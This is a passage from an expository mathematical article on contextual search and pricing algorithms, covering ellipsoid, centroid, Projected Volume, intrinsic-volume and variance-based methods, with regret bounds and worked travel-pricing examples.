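The right side keeps falling as $n$ grows while the left side stays fixed, so the exploring has to stop. Taking logarithms gives

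$$n \le 2d^2 \ln \frac{20R(d+1)}{\varepsilon}.$$

One factor of $d$ arises because up to $d$ radii may have to shrink, and the other because each cut reduces the ellipsoid's volume only slightly. With $R = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 56 exploring questions for two features, about 1,700 for ten and about 212,000 for a hundred.

For pricing, an exploring round costs at most $R$ and an exploiting round at most $\varepsilon$, so

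$$\text{Regret} \le 2Rd^2 \ln \frac{20R(d+1)}{\varepsilon} + T\varepsilon.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = Rd^2/T$ makes the last term $Rd^2$ and the total $O(Rd^2 \ln(T/d))$. A seller who doesn't know $T$ can restart the algorithm in phases of 2, 4, 16, 256 rounds and so on, with a smaller $\varepsilon$ each time, and still have regret of order $Rd^2 \ln T$. The bound on the number of exploring rounds also bounds the ε-ball loss, because the threshold is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value in all other rounds.

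The argument still works if value is a known increasing function of $\theta \cdot x$ with no sudden jumps. In many models of house prices, for example, $\theta \cdot x$ is the logarithm of the price. The learner searches for $\theta$ as before, then converts the result into a price.

### Tests with simulated buyers

Cohen and colleagues also tested EllipsoidPricing in simulations. The worst-case weights and contexts are too hard to compute, so they drew both at random, mostly as absolute values of normally distributed numbers. They used 5 to 30 features and 100 to 50,000 rounds. At first regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner was mostly exploring. Later it grew in proportion to $\ln T$, as the theorem predicts. Uniform, exponential and yes-or-no features gave similar results.

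In a second test, with 15 features, the contexts changed halfway through. In one version, about half of the features were zero until the change and then became active, much as trips that separate time from comfort might appear only late. The learner had almost stopped exploring by then, but it started again after the change, and its regret stayed low. This is how the algorithm should behave when a person's circumstances change but their values don't.

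The third test compared EllipsoidPricing with EXP4, a general-purpose algorithm that weights many candidate pricing rules and shifts weight towards those that earn well. EXP4 is so slow with many features that Cohen and colleagues used only two to seven. Even with the best learning rate they could find, EXP4 had far higher regret. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the buyers' valuations and ran both algorithms for 50,000 rounds. EXP4's regret was higher by 12,450 with two features and by 30,235 with five. A variant of EllipsoidPricing that uses shallow cuts, which leave a safety margin, did about as well as the original.

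If the weights and features in the noisy test came from the same distribution as in the comparison without noise, an average item was worth 0.5 with two features and 1.25 with five. In that case, EXP4 lost more than EllipsoidPricing by about half of the available value. An algorithm that loses so much has learned very little in 50,000 rounds, so EXP4 is a weak competitor, and the comparison mostly shows how much it helps to know that value is linear in the features.

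Niu and colleagues ran the same algorithm on features from real data sets and measured regret as a share of the total value on offer:

| Items for sale | Features | Rounds | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about film ratings | 100 | 100,000 | 8.48% |
| Airbnb stays | 55 | 74,111 | 4.57% |
| Advertising slots, all features | 1,024 | 100,000 | 8.04% |
| Advertising slots, only features that matter | 23 | 100,000 | 0.89% |

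These losses are much smaller than the theory guarantees. With 1,024 features, the limit on exploring questions is over two million, twenty times the number of rounds in the test, so the theorem does not rule out exploring in every round. The two advertising tests also show how much irrelevant features increase the loss. Only 23 of the 1,024 features affected value, and the learner lost nine times as much when it had to identify them itself.

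But no real buyer answered a question in any of these tests. For the film statistics, Niu and colleagues drew the hidden weights at random. For the stays and the advertisements, they fitted weights to recorded prices and clicks, and had a program accept or refuse according to those weights. The simulated buyers therefore had a fixed $\theta$. The tests show that the algorithm is fast and works well with realistic features, but they provide no evidence that people answer as the model assumes.

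### The cost of rounding up

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that EllipsoidPricing is not the best possible algorithm. Lobel and colleagues trace its main weakness to the rounding, which puts back most of the volume that the cut removed. With two features, the learner cuts away 50% of the volume and puts back 27%. With a hundred features, the guaranteed net loss is only about 0.5% per question, so halving the volume can take about 140 questions.

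Later algorithms have much smaller regret bounds. According to *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026), the best known bound for pricing is $O(d \log\log T + d \log d)$, proved by Liu and colleagues. With ten features and a million rounds, that expression is about 49, while $d^2 \ln(T/d)$ is about 1,150, ignoring constant factors and using natural logarithms.

Researchers still build on the ellipsoid method because it is simple and easy to adapt. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) uses it for buyers whose hidden weights drift over time. The seller keeps several ellipsoids at once, each allowing for a different amount of drift, and starts over when a buyer refuses a price that should have been safe. If $V$ is a known limit on the total distance $\theta$ moves, the regret is of order $(d^2 + d^{3/2}\sqrt{TV})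 \log^2 T$. Even a little drift can add a lot of regret. With $V = 1$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{TV}$ is 1,000.

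## Centroid cuts and the Projected Volume algorithm

The ellipsoid method belongs to a family of algorithms called cutting-plane methods. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (Louche and Ralaivola, 2015) describes the general scheme. A program searches for a point in a target set and keeps a convex region that is certain to contain that set. It tests a point near the centre of the region. If the point is outside the target set, a routine called an oracle supplies a plane with the whole set on one side, and the program discards the part of the region on the other side. In contextual search, the person acts as the oracle, and if the learner posts $x \cdot c$ for some central point $c$, the cut passes through $c$.

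The centre of an ellipsoid is easy to find, but Lobel and colleagues note that any ellipsoid-based method needs on the order of $d$ questions to remove a constant fraction of the volume, because it rounds the knowledge set up to an ellipsoid. A learner that keeps the exact knowledge set avoids this problem, but it must find a good centre for an irregular solid.

### Grünbaum's theorem

The usual choice is the centroid, or centre of gravity, which is the average of all the points in the set. Grünbaum (1960), in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes*, proved that every cut through the centroid of a convex set in $d$ dimensions leaves on each side at least a share

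$$\left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^d \ge \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368$$

of the volume. The share is 4/9 in the plane and falls towards $1/e$ as $d$ grows, but it never drops below $1/e$.

The proof shows that a cut through the centroid is most uneven when it divides a cone parallel to its base. The centroid of a cone lies $d/(d+1)$ of the way from the tip to the base, so the piece on the tip's side is a copy of the whole cone scaled by $d/(d+1)$ in every direction. Its share of the volume is therefore $(d/(d+1))^d$. In a triangle, for example, a line through the centroid parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area.

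After $n$ centroid cuts, at most $(1 - 1/e)^n$ of the original volume remains. Two questions therefore remove more than half of it, however many features there are, while the ellipsoid method may need about 140 questions to do so with a hundred features. One might expect a learner that always asks at the centroid to make close to the fewest possible mistakes.

### Why a small volume is not enough

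Lobel and colleagues use a thin rectangle to show why this expectation is wrong. Suppose the travel assistant knows that ten saved hours are worth between 595 and 605 dollars to the traveller, and that a full step up in comfort is worth between 0 and 700. Its knowledge set is a rectangle 70 times as long as it is wide. A question about a trip that only saves time cuts the rectangle in half lengthwise and shrinks the range for time from 10 dollars to 5, which is useless if the tolerance is 50 dollars. A question about comfort also removes half of the area, but it shrinks the range for comfort from 700 dollars to 350.

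The assistant could skip questions about trips it can already price, as the ellipsoid method does. That isn't enough, because a question about something uncertain can also remove volume in the wrong place. Take ten features. The first nine weights lie between 0 and some tiny number $s$, the tenth lies between 0 and 1, and earlier answers have established that

$$\frac{\theta_1}{s} + \dots + \frac{\theta_9}{s} + \theta_{10} \le 1.$$

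This knowledge set is a long spike. Almost all of its volume is at the thick end, where $\theta_{10}$ is small, so its centroid is only 1/11 of the way along. Suppose the tenth feature is worth 1,000 dollars, which puts the true weights at the tip, and every proposal offers that feature alone. Under the centroid rule, the assistant asks 91 dollars, then 174, then 249, and the traveller says yes each time. Each answer removes 61% of the volume but only 1/11 of the remaining range, because what is left is a slightly smaller copy of the same spike. The assistant makes 31 mistakes before it comes within 50 dollars of the true value, compared with four for ordinary bisection.

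Lobel and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. Once the learner has worked its way to the tip of a spike with $k$ features, the opponent offers a proposal that mixes those features with the next one. The refusal carves out most of a new spike with $k+1$ features, and a few more questions trim off the rest. Each stage costs order $k \log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, and the stages add up to order $d^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$. After scaling everything down to fit inside the unit ball, the plain centroid rule can make

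$$\Omega\!\left(d^2 \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

mistakes. This is no better in its dependence on $d$ than the upper bound for the ellipsoid method, even though each cut removes far more volume.

Choosing a different centre doesn't help. Lobel and colleagues explain that the same construction defeats a learner that splits the volume exactly in half, and that Vaidya's algorithm, a faster cutting-plane method, has the same weakness. For the absolute loss, Liu and colleagues report that the best known upper bound for exact halving was $2^{O(d \log d)}$, so its loss could be much larger than $d^2$.

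### Squaring off the known directions

Projected Volume, the algorithm of Lobel and colleagues, keeps a list $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}$ of directions in which the knowledge set $K$ is at most $\delta$ wide, where $\delta$ is much smaller than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. These directions are at right angles to one another, and each can combine several features. For example, an assistant that has only seen trips with the context $(0.7, 0.7)$ has learned the value of an equal mix of time and comfort, so its list contains that mix. The directions at right angles to everything in the list are still uncertain. They form the space $L$, and $\Pi_L K$ is the projection of $K$ onto $L$, like a shadow on a wall.

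Cylindrification replaces the knowledge set with a simpler shape that has the same shadow:

$$\mathrm{Cyl}(K, S) = \left\{ u + \sum_{i=1}^n y_i s_i \;:\; u \in \Pi_L K,\; \min_{v \in K} v \cdot s_i \le y_i \le \max_{v \in K} v \cdot s_i \right\}.$$

The learner combines every point of the shadow with every choice of values for the known directions within their separate ranges. This discards any information from the answers about how the known directions depend on the uncertain ones.

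For example, suppose the knowledge set is a thin triangle with corners $(0.59, 0)$, $(0.61, 0)$ and $(0.60, 0.75)$, where the first number is the weight on hours and the second is the weight on comfort. If the algorithm treats the weight on hours as known, it projects the triangle onto the comfort axis, which gives the interval from 0 to 0.75. The cylinder is the rectangle that combines this interval with the range for hours, 0.59 to 0.61. The triangle's centroid has a comfort weight of 0.25, which is lower than the rectangle's 0.375 because the triangle is wider at the bottom.

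Now a trip arrives that adds a full step of comfort and saves no time. The traveller values it at 300 dollars. The plain centroid rule sets a price of 250 dollars, which the traveller accepts, leaving a range of 500 dollars. Projected Volume sets a price of 375 dollars, which the traveller rejects, leaving a range of 375 dollars.

The advantage grows with the number of known directions. If the first nine weights of the ten-feature spike are on the list, the cylinder is a box. Its centroid is at the midpoint of the tenth feature's range, so Projected Volume bisects that range and makes four mistakes instead of 31.

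### The algorithm

The learner starts with the ball of radius 1 as its knowledge set $K$, an empty list $S$, and a value of $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon^2 / (16d(d+1)^2)$. With two features and a tolerance of 50 dollars, that is less than one cent. Each round then has five steps:

1. A context $x$ arrives.
2. The learner forms $\mathrm{Cyl}(K, S)$ and finds its centroid $c$.
3. The learner posts the threshold $x \cdot c$.
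4. The learner cuts $K$ according to the answer.
5. If some direction at right angles to the list now has a width of at most $\delta$, the learner adds it to $S$, and repeats this until no such direction remains.

Step 4 cuts the knowledge set, not the cylinder. Like the rounded-up ellipsoid, the cylinder contains vectors that earlier answers have ruled out, but the learner uses it only to choose a threshold and then discards it. The excess volume therefore does not accumulate across rounds.

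### Counting the mistakes

The proof tracks the volume of the shadow, $\Phi = \mathrm{vol}(\Pi_L K)$, which measures uncertainty only in the directions that still matter. The proof needs three facts.

- If the cylinder's width for the current context is more than $\varepsilon$, the answer removes at least $1/e^2$ of $\Phi$, or about 13.5%. A cut exactly through the centroid of the shadow would remove at least 37%. But the context may also involve known directions, and the last bit of uncertainty about those blurs the edge of the cut when the learner projects it onto $L$. Because $\delta$ is so small, the blurred edge still passes close to the centroid.
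- When a direction joins the list, the shadow loses a dimension and $\Phi$ can jump up, just as a sheet of paper has almost no volume but its face has a sizeable area. The jump is at most a factor of $d(d+1)^2/\delta$, because a centroid cut leaves at least $1/(d+1)$ of the width in every direction, and so no width can suddenly collapse to almost nothing. There are at most $d$ such jumps.
- While any direction remains uncertain, the shadow is at least $\delta$ wide every way and contains a small ball. This keeps $\Phi$ above order $(\delta/d)^{2d}$.

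If the cylinder's width is $\varepsilon$ or less, the threshold is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value and there is no mistake. So if $N$ is the number of rounds with a larger width, $N$ also bounds the number of mistakes. Leaving out constants, the three facts together give

$$\left(\frac{\delta}{d}\right)^{2d} \le \left(\frac{d(d+1)^2}{\delta}\right)^{d} \left(1 - \frac{1}{e^2}\right)^{N}.$$

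As in the proof for the ellipsoid method, taking logarithms limits the number of rounds. Here it gives $N = O(d \log(d/\delta))$, which is the same as

$$O\!\left(d \log \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

because $\delta$ is a fixed power of $\varepsilon$ divided by a power of $d$, and the logarithm turns those powers into constant factors. Once the list contains $d$ directions, no context has a width above $d\delta$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, and the mistakes stop for good.

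One factor of $d$ has disappeared compared with the ellipsoid method, but the constants are larger. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two proofs allow roughly the following numbers of mistakes:

| Features | Ellipsoid method | Projected Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 190 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 212,000 | 24,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, so they don't show which algorithm would do better on ordinary proposals. For small problems, though, the theory gives no reason to prefer the more complicated algorithm.

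No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d \log(1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}))$ mistakes, by the argument based on showing one feature at a time. In November 2026 Cosson and colleagues still cited $O(d \log(d/\varepsilon))$ as the upper bound for this loss. The logarithms in the two bounds differ by $1.5 \log d$, so the remaining gap depends only on the number of features.

The result also lowers the regret bound for pricing. Cohen and colleagues had shown how to convert any algorithm for the $\varepsilon$-ball loss into one for the pricing loss, and applying that conversion here gives a regret of $O(d \log(dT))$. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 160, compared with about 1,150 for EllipsoidPricing, ignoring constants.

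### The cost of finding a centroid

Computing a centroid exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody expects a fast exact method that works with many features, so Lobel and colleagues estimate the centroid by averaging the points visited on a random walk inside the solid. A small error is acceptable in their analysis, because a cut that narrowly misses the centroid still removes a constant share of the volume. They also know of no fast way to find the thinnest direction of a solid, so they fit an ellipsoid inside it and check the ellipsoid's shortest axis.

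The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it is far from practical. Finding the centroid to within a distance $\rho$ takes about $d^4/\rho$ steps of the random walk, and the proof requires a very small $\rho$. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.05, the formulas give about $10^{22}$ steps per question. A programmer would stop the walk much sooner and lose the guarantee. EllipsoidPricing takes only milliseconds.

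Lobel and colleagues left finding a faster algorithm as an open problem. For loose tolerances, the newer method of Cosson and colleagues provides one. It needs only order $d^2$ operations per round and computes no centroids. Every mistake adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the absolute loss, so the bound of $12\sqrt{d}$ on that loss keeps the expected number of mistakes below $12\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$. With a hundred features and a tolerance of 50 dollars, this limit is 2,400, a tenth of the limit proved for Projected Volume. With a tolerance of one dollar, it is 120,000, compared with about 30,000 for Projected Volume.

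### What changes when mistakes are visible

The Perceptron handles a problem that looks almost the same. The vector $\theta$ is again hidden, and contexts $x$ arrive one at a time, but the learner only has to guess whether $\theta \cdot x$ is positive or negative, and then finds out. This is like predicting whether the traveller will accept a trip at a price someone else has set, then immediately seeing whether they do.

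The Perceptron keeps a single estimate of $\theta$ and changes it only after a wrong guess, by moving it towards or away from the context. If $\theta$ and the contexts have length 1 and no context gives a value within $\gamma$ of zero, the Perceptron makes at most $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes, regardless of the number of features. Louche and Ralaivola prove the same limit for a cutting-plane method that uses the Perceptron to choose its test points.

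A learner in contextual search can't follow the rule of changing nothing after a correct guess, because it never finds out whether its guess was correct.

Lobel and colleagues work out how much this missing information would help. Suppose the traveller also said whether the ask was off by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner could then halve the volume of the knowledge set after each such mistake and otherwise leave the set unchanged. Every cut would pass more than $\varepsilon$ from $\theta$, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\theta$ would survive all of them. The set could never become thinner than that ball, so the learner would need no cylinders. If it starts from a ball of radius 2, to leave room for the small ball at the edge, it makes at most $d \log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. With a hundred features and a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 530 mistakes, compared with 24,000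 for Projected Volume.

Without the extra bit, the learner has to cut after every answer, and the argument fails because some cuts pass so close to $\theta$ that they remove part of the small ball around it. A seller can hardly expect a buyer to admit that a price was 300 dollars too low. A person using an assistant usually has less reason to hide the size of an error, so a designer could add a second question, such as "was that about right?", and learn after far fewer mistakes if people can judge that size reliably.

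## Better measures of what remains unknown

With one feature, bisection keeps the total absolute loss below 1 however long the game lasts. With many features, the volume arguments behind the ellipsoid method and Projected Volume give bounds on the total that grow with $\log T$. These arguments count the rounds in which the error exceeds some tolerance, which must be about $1/T$ to keep the total small over $T$ rounds. The count then includes many tiny errors, and the proofs bound each of them only by 1.

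The argument for one feature avoids this. If the interval has length $L$, the midpoint is off by at most $L/2$, and the answer shortens the interval by exactly $L/2$. The loss in each round is therefore at most the reduction in length, so the total loss can't exceed the starting length. Computer scientists call the length a potential, meaning a number that starts at a known value, never becomes negative, and falls in each round by at least some fixed fraction of the loss. Since 2018, progress on contextual search has mostly come from finding better potentials for problems with many features. Each potential has its own rule for choosing the threshold.

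### Area and perimeter

For two features, Paes Leme and Schneider show that neither of the obvious measures, the knowledge set's area and its perimeter, works alone. The perimeter is promising because it is proportional to the set's average width over all directions, and the width limits the loss.

Suppose the assistant's knowledge set is a thin diamond with corners (0.59, 0.5), (0.61, 0.5), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1), where the first number is the traveller's weight on hours and the second the weight on comfort. A trip that only adds comfort could be worth anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars, so the midpoint may be off by as much as 0.5, or 500 dollars. The traveller's answer halves the area, but only from 0.01 to 0.005. The square root of the area, which is a length and so easier to compare with the error, falls by only 0.03. The perimeter falls by 0.98, which is more than the largest possible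 error.

A trip that only saves time is worth between 590 and 610 dollars, so the midpoint is off by at most 0.01. The cut runs along the diamond's long diagonal and leaves a triangle. The perimeter falls by only 0.0002, a fiftieth of the possible loss, while the square root of the area again falls by 0.03.

Paes Leme and Schneider therefore switch between the two. Let $w$ be half the width for the current context and $h$ the length of the cut through the middle of the range.

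- If $w \ge h$, the learner posts the midpoint. The piece of boundary that the answer removes runs from one end of the cut to the edge of the range and back, a distance of at least $2w$. The cut, of length $h$, replaces it. The perimeter therefore falls by at least $2w - h \ge w$, and the error is at most $w$.
- If $w < h$, the learner posts the threshold that halves the area. The set contains two triangles with base $h$ and height $w$, so its area is at least $wh$, which is more than $w^2$. Halving the area reduces its square root by 29%, or at least $0.29w$, and the error is at most $2w$.

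The potential adds the two measures together, with enough weight on the area to cover an error of $2w$:

$$\Phi = \text{perimeter} + (4 + 2\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\text{area}}.$$

If each weight lies between 0 and 1, the knowledge set starts as a unit square, with perimeter 4 and area 1. The total loss is therefore at most $8 + 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 10.8. In the travel example that is about 10,800 dollars. This is a large sum when a trip is worth a few hundred, but the limit is the same whether there are a hundred trips or a hundred million.

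### Intrinsic volumes

With more features, the learner needs measures between length and volume. Integral geometry supplies them through a formula of Jakob Steiner's. If we inflate a convex set $K$ in the plane by adding every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, its area becomes

$$\text{area} + \text{perimeter} \cdot \varepsilon + \pi\varepsilon^2.$$

In $d$ dimensions, the inflated volume is a polynomial of degree $d$:

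$$V_d(K) + \kappa_1 V_{d-1}(K)\,\varepsilon + \kappa_2 V_{d-2}(K)\,\varepsilon^2 + \dots + \kappa_d V_0(K)\,\varepsilon^d,$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The numbers $V_j(K)$ are the intrinsic volumes of $K$. A box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ has $V_3 = abc$, $V_2 = ab + bc + ca$ and $V_1 = a + b + c$. In general $V_d$ is the ordinary volume, $V_{d-1}$ is half the surface area, and $V_1$ is a kind of length, even for shapes that have no obvious one. Paes Leme and Schneider mention a set of lecture notes on the subject with the title "What is the length of a potato?" One way to picture $V_j$ is as the average size of the shadow that $K$ casts on a random $j$-dimensional space, up to a constant factor.

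The general algorithm picks one intrinsic volume per round and posts the threshold that splits it equally. For a round, ball-like set it uses the ordinary volume. The thinner and more pointed the set, the lower the dimension of the measure it uses. In place of the two triangles, the proof uses a lemma about cones: a cone with base $K$ and height $h$ satisfies $V_{j+1} \ge h V_j(K)/(j+1)$. It follows that the chosen $V_j$ always loses at least a quarter of its size. The potential is

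$$\Phi = \sum_{j=1}^{d} j^2\, V_j(K)^{1/j},$$

where the $j$-th root turns each measure into a length. Paes Leme and Schneider bound its starting value, and with it the total absolute loss, by $O(d^4)$. (They bound the terms of this sum generously. The $j$-th intrinsic volume of the starting cube is the binomial coefficient $\binom{d}{j}$, which is at most $(ed/j)^j$, so the same proof gives $O(d^3)$.)

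Paes Leme and Schneider prove that even the midpoint rule, which led to the 28 refusals in a row, has a total absolute loss that doesn't grow with $T$. Their bound is $2^{O(d)}$, which is exponential in the number of features $d$. The intrinsic volumes make the dependence on $d$ polynomial.

For pricing, "Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes" combines intrinsic volumes with Kleinberg and Leighton's cautious search and proves a regret of $O(d^4 \log\log(dT))$. In the one-feature search, each refusal squares the length of the interval. A $j$-dimensional measure with $j > 1$ has to shrink more slowly. If the measure's $j$-th root is $\ell$ and a refusal is to reduce it to $\ell'$, the learner may first see about $(\ell/\ell')^j$ acceptances, each costing up to $\ell$. Their total cost stays bounded by a constant only if $\ell'$ is at least about $\ell^{1+1/j}$. With ten features, a refusal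 may therefore only raise the length to the power 1.1, and the learner goes through about seven times as many phases as with one feature.

This was the first contextual pricing bound to grow only with $\log\log T$, but the factor $d^4$ makes it weak in practice. With ten features, and ignoring constants, it improves on Projected Volume's $O(d \log(dT))$ bound only when $T$ has thousands of digits.

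### Inflating the knowledge set

Two years later, Liu and colleagues found a simpler way to use Steiner's polynomial. Instead of tracking its $d$ coefficients separately, they track the value of the polynomial itself, which is the volume of the inflated knowledge set. They call this the Steiner potential. The radius of the inflating ball depends on how uncertain the learner is about the current item:

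1. The learner computes the width for the context $x_t$ and finds the largest $i$ for which the width is at most $2^{-i}$.
2. It inflates the knowledge set by a ball of radius $z_i = 2^{-i}/(8d)$.
3. It posts the threshold that halves the inflated volume, then cuts the original, uninflated set according to the answer.

Inflation solves the problem of the ten-feature spike, where nearly all of the volume is at the thick end but the true weights are at the tip. A learner that halves the plain volume starts by asking 67 dollars for a feature worth up to 1,000. If the nine other weights are tiny, inflating the spike by a ball of radius 1/80 gives it roughly the same thickness along its whole length. Halving the inflated volume then means asking about 500 dollars, as ordinary bisection would. Inflation achieves the same effect as Projected Volume without keeping a list of the directions already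 known.

The main lemma states that each answer removes at least a quarter of the inflated volume. Suppose the answer is yes, so the learner keeps the part of the knowledge set above the threshold. Inflating that part gives two pieces:

- Above the threshold lies at most half of the old inflated volume, by the choice of threshold.
- Below it lies a strip of thickness $z_i$, where the inflation spills back over the cut. If $C$ is the size of the largest slice of the inflated set parallel to the cut, the strip's volume is at most $C z_i$. But the inflated set is at least $2^{-(i+1)}$ long in the direction of the context, so it contains two cones on that largest slice with a combined volume of at least $2^{-(i+1)} C/d = 4 C z_i$. The strip is therefore at most a quarter of the whole.

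Together the pieces make up at most three quarters of the old volume. A no works the same way.

The inflated volume can never fall below that of the inflating ball, so the learner can use a given $i$ in at most $O(d \log(1/z_i))$ rounds. Each of those rounds loses at most about $2^{-i}$, which gives a total of

$$\sum_i 2^{-i} \cdot O\!\left(d \log \frac{1}{z_i}\right) = O\!\left(d \sum_i 2^{-i}(i + \log d)\right) = O(d \log d).$$

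As the width shrinks, the loss per round halves at each level, while the number of rounds the learner may need grows only slowly, so the total loss converges. Using a single tiny radius for every round wouldn't be enough, because a bound on the number of halvings doesn't by itself show that few rounds have large losses. With ten features, the constants give a total of about 600.

For pricing, the learner cuts much closer to the low end. At width $2^{-2^i}$ it finds the point with only a share $2^{-2^{i-1}}$ of the inflated volume below it, and posts a price slightly lower than that. When the width is just under 1/256, for example, the share is 1/16. A refusal costs up to 1 but leaves at most a sixteenth of the volume. An acceptance costs at most 1/256 and removes at least 1/160. As in the cautious search, the losses from refusals and acceptances stay in balance. There are about $\log\log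 T$ levels with order $d$ refusals each, plus some extra refusals at the early levels, and the regret is

$$O(d \log\log T + d \log d).$$

Pricing needs its own proof because, as Feng and Rezaeimoghadam point out, a guarantee for the absolute loss doesn't automatically carry over to it.

Both of Liu and colleagues' algorithms run in time polynomial in $d$ and $T$. The time grows with $T$ because the learner has to estimate the volume of an inflated version of the knowledge set, which can gain a face in every round. The learner also lowers each threshold by a tiny random amount to keep the set from becoming too thin for the computation.

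### Half a standard deviation from the mean

In November 2026, Cosson and colleagues removed the remaining unnecessary loss by no longer using the knowledge set. They start with an easier problem, in which $\theta$ is drawn from a probability distribution that the learner knows. The learner updates this distribution after every answer. For a context $x$, the item's value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the current distribution. The learner tosses a fair coin and posts a price of either $\mu + \sigma/2$ or $\mu - \sigma/2$.

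Asking at the mean can reveal very little. Suppose a trip is worth nothing to the traveller with probability 10%, 100 dollars with probability 89%, and 1,000 dollars with probability 1%. The mean is 99 dollars and the standard deviation is 95. A question at 99 dollars only separates the worthless trips from the rest, and the expected standard deviation after the answer is still 85. A question at 147 dollars, half a standard deviation above the mean, separates out the rare 1,000-dollar trips, which account for most of the spread, and reduces the expected standard deviation to 30. A question at 51 dollars, half a standard deviation below the mean, does no better than one at the mean, so choosing between the upper and lower thresholds by coin flip gives an average of 57.

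Cosson and colleagues prove that if a coin flip decides whether to ask about a threshold half a standard deviation above or below the mean, the answer reduces the variance by at least 1/24 of its value in expectation, for any distribution with a finite standard deviation. Values within $\sigma/2$ of the mean account for at most a quarter of the variance, so at least one of the two tails accounts for three eighths or more, and the coin flip picks the threshold that separates that tail from the rest half the time.

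Their potential is the trace of the square root of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of $\theta$:

$$\Psi = \mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma} = \sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d,$$

where $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the standard deviations along the principal axes of the distribution. A volume multiplies such radii together, so one tiny radius can hide a large one. A sum can't hide it, and it is already in the same units as the loss. With two features, $\Psi$ is a quarter of the perimeter of the smallest box around the ellipse with radii $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The perimeter of the thin diamond hardly changed when the cut ran along its length, but a box around the diamond becomes half as thick.

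The last step connects one direction to the whole. For any context of length at most 1, the potential falls in expectation by at least as much as the standard deviation for that context. If $\sigma'$ and $\Psi'$ are the values after the answer, then

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; 24\,(\sigma - \mathbb{E}[\sigma']) \;\le\; 24\,(\Psi - \mathbb{E}[\Psi']).$$

Summed over all rounds, the expected loss is at most 24 times the starting value of $\Psi$. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere in the unit ball, each $\sigma_j$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d+2}$ and $\Psi$ starts just below $\sqrt{d}$.

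### The same rule without a prior

A real learner rarely knows the distribution, and an opponent may choose $\theta$ to be as awkward as possible. For this case, Cosson and colleagues replace the mean with an estimate $m$ and the square root of the covariance with a matrix $Q$. The learner starts with $m = 0$ and $Q = I/\sqrt{d}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. When a context $x$ arrives, it computes

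$$u = Qx, \qquad a = x \cdot u, \qquad r = \|u\|,$$

and tosses a coin to decide between the thresholds $m \cdot x + r/2$ and $m \cdot x - r/2$. The update depends on whether the answer points back towards the estimate or away from it.

- After a no to the higher threshold or a yes to the lower one, the learner moves $m$ by $\frac{r}{4a}u$ and subtracts $\frac{1}{4a}uu^\top$ from $Q$.
- After a yes to the higher threshold or a no to the lower one, it moves $m$ by $\frac{r}{2a}u$ and adds $\frac{1}{2a}uu^\top$ to $Q$.

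In both cases $m$ moves in the direction of $u$ after a yes and in the opposite direction after a no.

In the earlier example, the traveller's first trip has $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a true value of 660 dollars. Here $r$ is 707 dollars, so the assistant either asks for 354 dollars or offers to pay the traveller 354. The traveller would say yes to either. If the assistant asks for 354, its estimate for this trip rises from 0 to 354 dollars, and $r$ grows to 1,061. If it offers to pay, the estimate rises to only 177, and $r$ shrinks to 530.

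No earlier algorithm in this line lets an answer increase the recorded uncertainty about the very item in question. It is necessary here because the ellipsoid that $Q$ describes need not contain $\theta$. A learner that had become too confident around a wrong estimate would otherwise take a long time to correct it. The potential in the proof covers this risk with a second term:

$$\Phi = \mathrm{Tr}\,Q + (\theta - m)^\top Q^{-1} (\theta - m).$$

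The second term is large when $\theta$ is far from the estimate relative to the recorded uncertainty. The learner can't compute $\Phi$ because it depends on the hidden $\theta$, but it never needs to. If $\theta$ were random with covariance $\Sigma$, the lowest average value of $\Phi$ over all choices of $m$ and $Q$ would be $2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma}$, so $\Phi$ is the counterpart of the potential used when the distribution is known.

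At the start, each term of $\Phi$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$. In each round the expected loss is at most six times the expected fall in $\Phi$, so the expected total loss is at most $12\sqrt{d}$. With ten features this is about 38, compared with about 600 from the proof for the Steiner potential. The bound applies to the average loss over the coin tosses, and it holds even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and chooses each context after seeing all the earlier answers but before the next toss.

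Each round takes $O(d^2)$ work, as with the ellipsoid method, because the learner only multiplies a matrix by a vector and makes a simple update.

The result grew out of a related problem, in which a broker offers one price to a buyer and a seller and learns only whether they trade. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested the first proof of a $\sqrt{d}$ bound for that problem, where the best bound independent of $T$ had been $O(d\,6^d)$. Cosson and colleagues then simplified the argument, extended it to contextual search, and checked all the proofs in the proof language Lean. That month, Sakaue (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* that the same dependence on $d$ holds when some of the answers are randomly reversed.

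### How both $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ can be optimal

The lower bound of order $d$ that Liu and colleagues give for the absolute loss does not rule out a total of $12\sqrt{d}$, because the two results allow different values of $\theta$. Liu and colleagues let $\theta$ be anywhere in a cube, with each weight between −1 and 1, while Cosson and colleagues keep it in the unit ball.

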